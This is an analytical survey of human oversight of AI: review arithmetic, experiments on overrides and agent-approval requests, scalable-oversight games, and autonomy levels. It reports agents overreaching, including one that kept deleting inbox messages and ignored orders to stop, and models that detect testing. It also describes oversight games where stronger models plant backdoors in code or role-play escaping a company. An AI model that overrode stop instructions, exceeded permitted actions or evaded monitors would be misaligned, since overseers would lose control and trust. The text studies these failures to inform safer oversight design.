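A keyholder who can halt an AI system also has to recognise when a halt would help. A stop button would not have helped Tong's warehouse operator, because she knew nothing about the failing bracket. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what people need if they are to reduce the risks of a system they supervise. They argue that such a person is effective only with all four of the following:

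- causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what results from it;
- epistemic access, enough knowledge to see a risk and to know which action would reduce it;
- self-control, the ability to decide on that action and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, a real wish to reduce the risk.

People can lack one of these while having the others. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an AI agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. She could see the problem and wanted to end it, but she lacked causal power because her instructions had no effect. Someone watching a fleet of self-driving cars through an uneventful shift may lose self-control, in this technical sense, because nobody can concentrate for that long.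 A racist admissions officer who overturns a system's high rankings of Black applicants has the first three but not the fourth.

A reliable system makes these conditions harder to meet. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence, becomes more likely when the machine is usually right, because it is then sensible to attend to other work. After a long period without bad consequences, people may develop what psychologists call learned carelessness. They also get less practice at the task, so they may lose the skill needed to spot a mistake. And if the system is improving, what its reviewers know about its weaknesses comes from earlier versions.

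### When an override improves the result

Suppose a system chooses between two answers and is right with probability a. A reviewer overrides a share c of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. The reviewer then changes the accuracy by

(1 − a) × c − a × f

If a system is right 75% of the time, a reviewer who catches 60% of its wrong answers and mistakenly overrides 5% of its right ones raises accuracy by about 11 percentage points. If the system improves to 95%, the same reviewer lowers accuracy by nearly 2 points, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more right answers to override. A reviewer who errs at the same rate on right and wrong answers helps only while that rate is below the system's own error rate, 1 − a, where a is the system's accuracy. The same limit applies in the off-switch game.

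Accuracy counts all mistakes as equally bad. This reviewer is worth having even at 95% if letting a wrong answer through is more than about 1.6 times as bad as spoiling a right one.

Experiments show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combined systems. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

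| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was the better of the two. One set of experiments in the sample shows both outcomes under almost identical conditions. People judged either hotel reviews, some of them fake, or images of birds, with advice from an AI that was 73% accurate on both tasks. On the hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, and giving them the final say lowered accuracy from the AI's 73% to 69%. On the birds, people alone were 81% accurate, and they reached 90% with the AI's advice.

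Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This would explain why the override helped in one case and hurt in the other. If they are right, a reviewer of an improving system could start out more accurate than the system, as people were with the bird images, and end up less accurate, as they were with the hotel reviews, without getting any worse at the task.

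Giving people an explanation of the AI's advice, or a measure of its confidence, made no significant difference on average. This is discouraging for proposals that rely on explanations to provide epistemic access. But the results varied greatly, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular setting. *Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise cites findings that the benefits of human-AI teams depend heavily on the task. Most of the tasks in the experiments were artificial and asked people to choose from fixed options. The experiments also measured ordinary performance, which may be weak evidence of a person's value in preventing a rare disaster.

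Designers can try to send people only the cases where they are likely to help. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The system proceeds if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On some tasks, restricting people to the proposed set made the joint decisions more accurate. But when the set's only answer is wrong, no person sees the case. The guarantee also holds only if new cases resemble those used to calibrate the method, so developers would have to recalibrate it after each update.

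### Judges and risk scores

A rule can leave the decision to a person without giving that person the means to evaluate the machine. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The court allowed judges to consult its scores but not to let a score determine a sentence, and it required written warnings about the tool's limitations. As Rost points out, the court could not verify the method because the developer claimed it as a trade secret. The ruling did little to help judges evaluate the scores.

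Research that Rost cites found COMPAS only marginally better than untrained volunteers at predicting reoffending, so the capability gap was not the obstacle, and a judge who knows the case may well have good reason to depart from the score. But the score can also change how the judge sees the case, because people who see a high number first tend to notice the evidence that fits it. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing people the machine's output only after they have formed their own view. Making people think about a case for a while before deciding seems to weaken the effect, but it also makes them less willing to accept the system.

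It is hard to tell from court records whether judges improve decisions when they depart from risk scores. If a judge imprisons someone despite a low score, nobody can observe whether that person would have reoffended if free.

### Professionals with a biased adviser

Researchers can avoid that problem by running an experiment in which they know how every candidate performed. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre did this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people add up numbers under time pressure and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people.

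Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally often, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Some people overrode its advice in ways that matched their own discriminatory preferences, so overrides could undo a correction the developers had made.

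These professionals could reject any recommendation and knew what was wrong with the generic AI, but they lacked a reason to act on that knowledge. The experiment paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, and nothing for fairness. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had a role conflict, which weakened the fourth condition.

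Discrimination shows up as a pattern across many decisions, so a person choosing between two applicants is also badly placed to detect it. An auditor comparing the outcomes of several hundred men and women would find it more easily. In the Commission's summary of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion for people who review their own decisions one at a time, but it did not test an independent reviewer who could see all the results and had the authority to withdraw the AI.

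### Approving an agent's actions

People who use AI agents face a similar task when an agent asks permission to act. Yan had 113 people with no professional background in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the 18 actions the agent attempted, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass nobody had asked for.

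One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, an AI model let eight necessary actions through and sent the other ten to the person. Members of a third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| | Person reviews everything | AI screens first | Person sets rules |
|---|---|---|---|
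| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when the person was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules were meant to settle decisions in advance, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved most of the overreach when the requests arrived. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. After adjustment, the group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed everything (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). It also blocked less than the group with AI screening, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment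 ended, so part of the difference may come from who joined it.

Approving overreach was not always a mistake. In the group that reviewed everything, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they welcomed it, but only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. The group approved 94% of necessary actions and 40% of overreaching ones, so these people could tell the two apart to some extent.

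That may still not be good enough when overreach is rare. In the experiment, overreach made up seven of the 18 actions. Suppose instead that an agent takes 1,000 actions and 10 of them are overreach. At the same rates, a person who reviewed them all would stop about six of the 10, along with 58 of the 990 that were needed. At the experiment's pace of eight seconds per action, the review would take more than two hours.

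*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Its participants supervised more or less closely depending on the risk, their trust in the agent and the time they had. In Yan's experiment, people who received 10 requests did not block a larger share of overreach than those who received 18. But the sessions lasted about 11 minutes and put no real money or data at stake, so they were a poor test of fatigue.

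Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, including those who had let most of the overreach through. So governors' confidence is weak evidence that they are effective. A developer could get better evidence by mixing known faults into the cases reviewers see, then counting how many faults they catch and how many sound cases they reject.

### When a reviewer provides cover

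Results like these underlie an objection to requiring human oversight at all. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. He argues that the policies depend on oversight that the evidence suggests people often cannot provide. An agency can then justify an otherwise unacceptable system by pointing to its human reviewer. If the system does harm, the reviewer takes the blame instead of the agency that bought it or the company that built it. According to Sterz and colleagues, Green wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before any rule relies on them to do so.

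A common reply is that this is a problem only for nominal oversight, in which a reviewer has the title but no real chance of preventing harm. The four conditions make this reply more precise. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An official with ten seconds to check a score whose basis is secret does not meet that standard. The agency may try to blame the official, but most of the responsibility remains with those who designed the job.

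The reply successfully defends the idea of a governor, but not a law that merely requires a reviewer. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could reject any recommendation and had been warned about the bias. If a defender of oversight dismisses them as nominal reviewers because they failed, the reply becomes empty, since no failure could ever count against real oversight. To avoid this, someone would have to measure in advance whether the reviewers can do the job, which is close to what Green proposes.

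His criticism applies most strongly to people who review individual decisions. A governor who can withdraw a whole system may act on evidence from thousands of cases and has far fewer decisions to get right. Even so, a company could cite an off switch as proof that a product is safe when nobody there has the information or the will to use it.

### The law of requisite variety

The difficulties so far arise even when the system is no more capable than its reviewer. A widening capability gap adds another, which people often explain through a principle that the English cybernetician W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. His law of requisite variety relates the number of different disturbances that can affect a system, D, to the number of different responses available to its regulator, R. Suppose that under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then the number of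 different outcomes is at least

D / R

If 100 different faults can arise and the regulator has 10 responses, at least 10 different outcomes remain possible. The regulator needs 100 responses to produce the one desired outcome every time. A more capable AI can do more things and so can go wrong in more ways, which suggests that its governor must become more capable too.

This conclusion holds for steering a system but not for stopping it. A halt leads to much the same outcome whatever the fault was, so the assumption that different disturbances have different results no longer holds. A governor that can only run or halt the system can cut short many kinds of fault, but it cannot keep the system working through them. Restoring a saved version is almost as simple, provided the harm has not spread beyond what was saved.

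If a sound update and a harmful one look the same to the governor, it must treat them alike and will be wrong about one of them. Halting whenever there is doubt avoids the harm but gives up most of the benefit, as with an update gate that rejects everything. A capability gap therefore weakens the governor's ability to judge when to stop a system more than it weakens its power to do so.

### Weaker overseers against stronger systems

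One way to narrow the gap is scalable oversight, in which a weaker but trusted AI system supervises a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the chance of successful oversight changes with the difference in capability between the two. They had language models play games in which a Guard tries to catch or contain an opponent called Houdini.

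They rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess. A Guard with score G beats a Houdini with score H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so a player 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Each model had a general score, taken from a public website where people vote on models' answers, and separate scores for its skill as Guard and as Houdini in each game. The researchers' model of the relationship has three stages. Below some level of general ability, a player is hopeless at the game. Above that level its skill rises in a straight line, and eventually it stops rising because there is nothing left to learn. From the fitted lines they estimated the overseer's chance of success against a system whose general score is 400 points higher.

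| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The Debate result looks better than it is because a judge guessing at random would succeed half the time, whereas guessing almost never works in the other games.

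The lines also show that added ability can favour either the overseer or the system it oversees. In Debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at winning judges over. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from added ability than overseers did. Stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding a working backdoor from the Guard. This suggests that developers should choose forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the system it oversees.

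These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which each trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Shorter steps are easier, but every step must succeed. Suppose the total gap is 400 points, and the game gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. A single step then has a 50% chance of success. Two 200-point steps have a 76% chance each, or about 58% for both, so the chain helps. Without the advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps about 6%.

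Engels and colleagues studied simplified games and instructed the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be. The escapes were role-played, and the backdoors were often obvious to humans. The researchers played out only single steps, then calculated the results for whole chains by assuming that failures at different steps are unrelated, which is wrong if two successive overseers share a blind spot. The results still show that oversight of a stronger system can fail most of the time even when the overseer is competent and trying to succeed, but the percentages are not forecasts for any real system and do not measure human overseers.

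The risk also accumulates for systems that improve. Engels and colleagues note that if each round of oversight has the same chance p of a failure that permanently ends human control, the chance of still having control after n rounds is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, that chance falls to about half after 69 rounds. The formula counts only permanent failures, which strengthens the case for rollback, because an overseer who misses a bad update but can still reverse it has not yet lost control.

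### When people cannot follow the system's reasons

If an AI system is far more capable than people, they might be unable to follow its reasoning even with full access to it. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed this could not happen. He calls the assumption cognitive comparability, meaning that the governors and the governed have minds of roughly the same kind and ability.

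To see what depends on it, he imagines an AI that governs people within a limited area, such as checking compliance with a treaty, and is far more capable than any human institution. A constitution lets people suspend or dissolve the AI, which is at least trying to do its job. He then applies six conditions for legitimate authority.

| Condition | What goes wrong | Could it be put right? |
|---|---|---|
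| Legitimacy | Citizens cannot assess the reasons for decisions | Only with new political theory |
| Non-domination | The AI could interfere in people's lives at will, even if it never does | Only with new political theory |
| Subsidiarity (deciding at the lowest level that can do so effectively) | Each success is a reason to give the AI more to decide | Perhaps, with better institutions |
| Resilience | Everything depends on one system | Perhaps, with better institutions |
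| Accountability | Overseers cannot evaluate the AI's answers | Perhaps, with technical progress |
| Corrigibility | The AI could get around its constraints | Perhaps, with technical progress |

Rost calls the first four failures structural because they would persist however engineers built the AI. He thinks institutional reform could not fix the first two, because better rules or officials would not close the gap that causes them.

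He also argues that safeguards which now back one another up would fail together. A central bank may explain itself poorly, but legislators can still question its governor, judge the results and appoint someone else. With a vastly more capable AI, all of these checks depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate what it does.

One objection is that Rost's conclusion follows from his definitions. He takes his conditions from democratic theory, which requires that people can understand and contest decisions, and applies them to a system he defines as beyond their understanding. He replies that the test isn't rigged, because the same conditions give mixed results for existing institutions. Those results show that the conditions can be used to distinguish between institutions, but not that the imagined AI could ever have met them. Rost concedes that if the AI's reasoning turned out to be merely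 hidden, and better tools could make it intelligible, the failure of legitimacy would become a technical problem.

His argument concerns an AI that governs people, and only part of it applies to people who govern an AI. An engineer who blocks an update does not exercise political authority over the model, and can explain the decision to the public in ordinary terms. Legitimacy becomes a problem again when officials adopt an AI's recommendations without being able to explain them. Non-domination applies more broadly because it depends on what a system can do, so an AI with no formal authority would still dominate people who could not in practice stop it.

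The failures of accountability and corrigibility carry over most directly, and they are the two that Rost thinks technical progress might resolve. His comparison of existing arrangements for governing AI also found that good institutional design improves corrigibility more readily than legitimacy or non-domination, although he was the only rater. So his argument does not prove that people cannot govern a more capable AI, but it does identify the ability to evaluate its work independently as the first thing they would lose.

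Some inspections don't require inspectors to be as capable as the people they inspect. Rost gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors count centrifuges and measure isotopes. He thinks AI has no equivalent, because a test can show that a model can do something but not that it can't, and recent models can often detect when someone is testing them.

That is true of a model's capabilities, but a person or a simple program can check which version is running, which files it can change and whether anyone has altered the update gate, without understanding how the model reasons. Rost suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge its work. Outside those areas, an update could make the system worse while leaving all permissions and files in order, and overseers would have no evidence for rejecting the update.

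## The case for fitting oversight to the context

A reviewer may worsen a system's results on one task and improve them on another. People who treat oversight as a design choice therefore ask what a system does, how often it fails and who would check it before deciding how much oversight it needs. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on when people should rely on AI, which found that no single arrangement of human involvement suits every setting.

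### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) set out this view in detail in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They measure an agent's autonomy by how far its developer has designed it to work without its user. Autonomy in this sense is separate from capability, which is how well the agent performs, and from agency, which is its capacity to form an intention and act on it. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it can run unsupervised all day. An agent that can browse the web and run code has much more agency, but its developer can still make it ask before every step.

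In the running example, a user asks an agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and computer stay the same at all five levels, and only the user's role changes.

| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user, while the agent suggests searches and summaries | Directs every step |
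| 2 | Collaborator | Both, dividing the tasks between them | Edits the plan and can take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, asking for advice as it goes | Pauses the agent and requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Approves or refuses certain actions, such as logging in to a database |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Reads the logs and can press an emergency off switch |

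Feng and colleagues recommend different levels for different kinds of work. They consider Level 1 well suited to expert work in which mistakes have serious consequences, and Level 4 to tasks with many minor decisions. They accept that the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. Their exceptions are agents in a closed environment and tasks so complex that a user would introduce errors the agent would have avoided.

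The levels differ in how much routine involvement the user has, but all of them, including Level 5, keep an off switch that can stop the agent. However, a "user" in this scheme can be another AI agent, so a human need not control the switch.

Other writers tie autonomy more closely to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an earlier scheme in which AI reaches higher levels of autonomy as it becomes more general, and notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) takes a middle position, in which an organisation considers an agent's capability when deciding how much autonomy to allow it, but capability alone does not determine the decision. On this view, an update that makes a system more capable is not in itself permission to supervise it less.

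Feng and colleagues' own proposal for measuring autonomy blurs the distinction between autonomy and capability. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds user involvement until the agent passes the tasks. An agent that succeeds alone counts as Level 5. The method measures how much help the agent needs to finish its work, which is close to capability. An agent that finished every task while leaking private data might still pass.

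### Who gets the final say

People change how hard they work when a machine shares the job, so the best arrangement depends on them too. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model a manager who gives the final say to either an employee or an AI. The AI finds the manager's best option with probability E. The employee finds the available options with probability h, which depends on effort, and picks a personal favourite that is worth a fraction α of the best option to the manager. Whoever lacks the final say can still make a recommendation, which counts if the other has found nothing. If the best option is worth 100, the manager can expect

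100 × [E + (1 − E) × h × α] when the AI has the final say

100 × [h × α + (1 − h) × E] when the employee has it

The employee has less reason to make an effort when the AI usually decides. Let β be the share of the employee's own benefit that survives when the manager's best option goes ahead. If the cost of effort rises with its square, and with suitable units, h is 1 − E under the AI's authority and 1 − βE under the employee's. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the results are:

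| How often the AI finds the best option | Value with AI authority | Value with employee authority |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74 | 81 |
| 80% | 84 | 86 |
| 95% | 95 | 92 |

The manager should leave the decision with the employee in the first two cases and with the AI in the third, so a rule that always favoured one of them would sometimes be wrong.

A better AI can also make the manager worse off. Under the same assumptions, a manager with no AI gets 90. If an AI that succeeds 44% of the time has the final say, the manager gets only 72, because the employee puts in less effort. The AI must succeed about 89% of the time before the manager does better with it than without it. Athey and colleagues conclude that a company may benefit from limiting its AI's reliability, or even biasing it towards options the employee dislikes, so that the employee keeps paying attention.

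This result is theoretical, and the basic model leaves out the failure that matters most for an improving system, which is confidently recommending a harmful option. In the model, the AI either finds the best option or finds nothing. The model also assumes a manager who assigns the final say, so it compares ways of delegating a decision and does not consider a system with nobody above it.

### When approval should be a step

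For agents that take many actions in a row, the choice about oversight comes up at every step. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) define governing as balancing task completion against the losses that running agents can cause, such as legal penalties and data breaches. They treat human approval as one step that a policy can call for, and ask when it should happen, what the reviewer should see and what mechanism should decide.

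Supporters of context-dependent oversight argue mainly that harm often comes from a sequence of actions. Reading a database or sending an email may be harmless on its own, but reading confidential records and then emailing an outsider may be a leak. A reviewer who sees only the email cannot tell whether it is part of a leak.

In their design, software outside the agent intercepts each proposed action and evaluates it in light of the steps so far. Each policy returns a number π between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the action would violate it, and the software combines them:

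v = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × …

Suppose an agent has read records with a sensitivity of 3 out of 5 and now wants to send an email outside the company. The policy against leaks returns 3/5 = 0.6. If a second policy returns 0.2, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68. The company's thresholds determine whether the software lets the action through, pauses it for a person or ends the task. The company also sets a risk budget, which caps the expected number of violations across all its agents.

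The scores are not yet calibrated probabilities, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has enough labelled records to check whether actions scored at 0.6 are violations 60% of the time. Adding policies also raises the combined score, so ten policies that each return 0.1 produce 0.65 and could block an action that none of them would block alone. The paper reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan work for Kyvvu, a company that develops such software.

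### A break-even rule for review

A short calculation gives a rule for when a person's approval is worth having. It extends the off-switch game to unequal stakes. Suppose a good action gains G, a bad one loses L, and the system proposes a good action with probability p. A reviewer errs at rate e, stopping that share of the good actions and letting through that share of the bad ones. On average, each proposed action is worth

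pG − (1 − p)L without review

p(1 − e)G − (1 − p)eL with review

Ignoring the cost of the reviewer's time, review pays when

e / (1 − e) < (1 − p)L / (pG)

If an action has a 0.95 probability (p) of being good, and a bad action loses as much as a good one gains, review improves on having no review only when the reviewer's error rate (e) is below 5%, as in the original game. If a bad action loses a hundred times what a good one gains, review still helps when the reviewer is wrong up to 84% of the time.

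The 84% figure applies at stakes where the unreviewed system loses more than it gains, so almost anything that stops most of its actions will help. Switching the system off would be better still, unless the reviewer errs less than 16% of the time, so the 84% figure does not justify using careless reviewers. The table gives both limits for p = 0.95 and G = 1.

| Loss from a bad action | Average value without review | Review beats no review if e is below | Review beats switching off if e is below |
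|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 5% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 34% | 66% |
| 19 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | −4.05 | 84% | 16% |

A reviewer who errs 20% of the time does harm in the first row and is worth having in the next two. In the last row, running the system with this reviewer is better than running it without one, but nobody should run it at all. The claim that oversight must fit the context is based on this arithmetic. EU law also ties oversight measures to risk and context.

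Review also costs time. If k is the cost of reviewing one action, including the delay, review pays when

(1 − p)(1 − e)L − peG > k

Suppose the gain and the loss are both $10, p is 0.95, and the reviewer errs 2% of the time. The left side is then $0.49 − $0.19 = $0.30, which pays for 36 seconds of a reviewer who costs $30 an hour. If the loss rises to $1,000, the left side is about $49, which pays for more than an hour and a half of the reviewer's time.

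The harm from delay depends on how much other work is waiting. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who must check AI drafts while other tasks queue for their attention. A draft is worth reviewing only if its probability of error exceeds a threshold that rises as the queue grows. An AI that produces drafts faster can therefore lead people to check each one less, even if the drafts are no more reliable.

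A reviewer's error rate may also depend on how many actions the reviewer has to check. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 actions and then makes more and more mistakes. A guard program rated 125 difficult actions by a coding agent and sent the riskier ones to this reviewer. When the guard sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows only that more review can be less safe if reviewers tire this way.

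Where to place the reviews also matters in a long task, because later work builds on earlier work. If every action were alike and had no effect on later ones, the rule would lead to reviewing all of them or none. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) models a person who can check only some stages, where each check corrects the work so far and guides what follows. The best schedule minimises the sum of the remaining mismatch with what the person wanted and the effort of checking.

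### What improvement does to the rule

The case for reviewing each action weakens as a system becomes more reliable. If a bad action loses ten times what a good one gains, and the system is right 95% of the time, review is worthwhile only when the reviewer's error rate is below 34%. That limit falls to 9% when the system is right 99% of the time, and to 1% at 99.9%. If Athey and colleagues are right that people put in less effort when they work with a better machine, the reviewer's error rate rises as the limit falls.

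Accuracy alone does not determine how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed human review at a rate of 39.2% and the other at 29.6%. Two versions of the same system could differ in this way, so an update that barely changes accuracy may still call for more or less review.

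A more serious difficulty is that p always comes from the past. Suppose a system has been right 99.9% of the time and a bad action loses a hundred times what a good one gains. On that record, review pays only if the reviewer errs less than about 9% of the time. Now the system updates itself, and there is a 2% chance that the update has cut its accuracy to 80%. The expected error rate becomes

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.2 ≈ 0.005

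or five times the old rate, and the limit for the reviewer rises to 33%. Someone who errs 20% of the time was not worth consulting before the update but is worth consulting just after it. The rule therefore favours close review after each change, tapering off as evidence about the new version comes in.

That evidence can take a long time to collect. If the reviewer errs 10% of the time at the same stakes, dropping review is justified only when the system's error rate is below about 0.11%. To be 95% confident of that, a developer needs about 2,700 actions in a row without a bad one. If a bad action loses 10,000 times what a good one gains, the developer needs about 270,000. A system that updates every week may never build such a record for any one version. These counts are also valid only if somebody would notice a bad action, which is less likely once review has stopped.

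Supporters of flexible oversight have partial answers. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate lapses when the agent's specifications or environment change, although renewal can be quicker after a minor update. In Kaptein and colleagues' design, the software computes a fingerprint of the agent's definition at the start of each task and blocks the agent if the fingerprint has changed since registration. Both measures suit an agent that changes occasionally, but they may miss gradual changes in an agent's behaviour as it saves notes.

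### Who sets the stakes

The rule also requires values for G and L, and the person choosing them may not bear the loss. Suppose a good action earns a company $1, while a bad one costs the company $10 and outsiders another $90. If the system is right 99% of the time, review is worthwhile for the company only if the reviewer errs less than 9% of the time. Counting outsiders' losses raises that limit to about 50%, so the company would have no financial reason to use a reviewer who errs 20% of the time, even though the overall benefit would justify it.

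Companies often classify their own agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), for example, gives organisations a scheme for sorting their agents into risk tiers, based partly on Feng and colleagues' levels. Even an honest classification can be contentious. Turan had a language model play three reviewers and label the 125 actions as each one. It labelled 87 safe as the pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as the cautious one. People who differ in their tolerance for risk could disagree in the same way.

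Competition adds pressure to choose the lower tier, because a company that classifies its agent as low-risk can sell a faster product with fewer interruptions. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and found controls that let users interrupt an agent or take over from it. Developers already have reason to offer these controls, which make products easier to use, but the researchers still want regulators to require them. Otherwise, a developer might remove them for convenience, under market pressure or after a test showed users preferred a version without them. K. J. Kevin Feng also led the work on autonomy levels, so a person can favour flexible levels and still want some controls required by law.

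Outside certification is the natural alternative to self-classification. Feng and colleagues suggest that government agencies, nonprofits or for-profit companies could issue the certificates. Certification would work less well if developers could choose and pay their certifiers, who would then have a reason to be lenient. Outsiders would also have to set L for everyone the agent affects, not only for the company.

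A third objection concerns errors too rare to appear in any record. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers cannot list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, so people must be able to judge its work while it runs. A defender of the rule can answer that uncertainty about p calls for a cautious estimate and therefore more review. But the estimate can become a guess, because a clean record of several thousand actions is consistent with an error rate of either one in a billion or one in 10,000. If a bad action would lose a million times what a good one gains, review is nearly pointless at the first rate, while at the second nobody should run the system without it.

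Even then, having a person approve each action may not solve the problem. In the Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, the management professor Michael Santoro argues that a last-moment override is least reliable where the stakes are highest. He imagines soldiers who see a white van after receiving a report that links one to a threat. If the situation is too unusual for a model trained on many operations, he sees no reason to expect better from a tired person with seconds to decide. He says commanders should settle in advance how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians, and operators should watch for signs that the whole system is failing.

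Santoro offers no data, and his argument assumes that the operator knows no more than the system does. That assumption fails when, for example, a soldier has just learned by radio that the van belongs to a hospital. Santoro would also keep people with standing power to intervene when the system breaks down, so his case is only against routine approval of individual decisions.

### Varying the review and keeping the power

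This points to a compromise in which routine review varies with the context but someone always keeps the power to block, halt or reverse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who use its coding agent already work somewhat like this. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without approving every action.

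The interruptions are weaker evidence of safety than they may seem. Users interrupted most often (32%) to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Since users were mostly steering the work, little can be inferred about whether they would catch a harmful action. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave early.

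*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more formal version of the compromise. Automatic rules handle actions that are low-risk and reversible, and people review the rest. These reviewers have the authority to stop an agent or roll back its work. Each reviewer has a maximum load. When requests exceed it, the organisation must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers, so that a growing queue doesn't lower the standard of review. Planting known errors among the requests keeps reviewers in practice when real errors are rare.

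Irreversible actions need separate treatment, because the power to halt a system is no use once the harm has happened. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions, or about 8,000, were irreversible. At eight seconds each, the pace in Yan's experiment, one person could review them all in about 18 hours. But Claude classified the actions, and it saw each one in isolation. If people reviewed only the actions labeled irreversible, an irreversible action with the wrong label would go ahead without review.

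Defenders of context-dependent oversight would still dispute that the standing power must be universal, since it has costs too. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that an update goes badly wrong, and a team on call would halt it in time to prevent a $900,000 loss in 80% of such cases. The team is then worth

0.01 × 0.8 × $900,000 = $7,200 a month

For a keyboard app where the loss would be $1,000, the same protection is worth $8 a month. That might justify a button that restores the old vocabulary, but not a team. A switch can also add danger if an attacker gains control of it.

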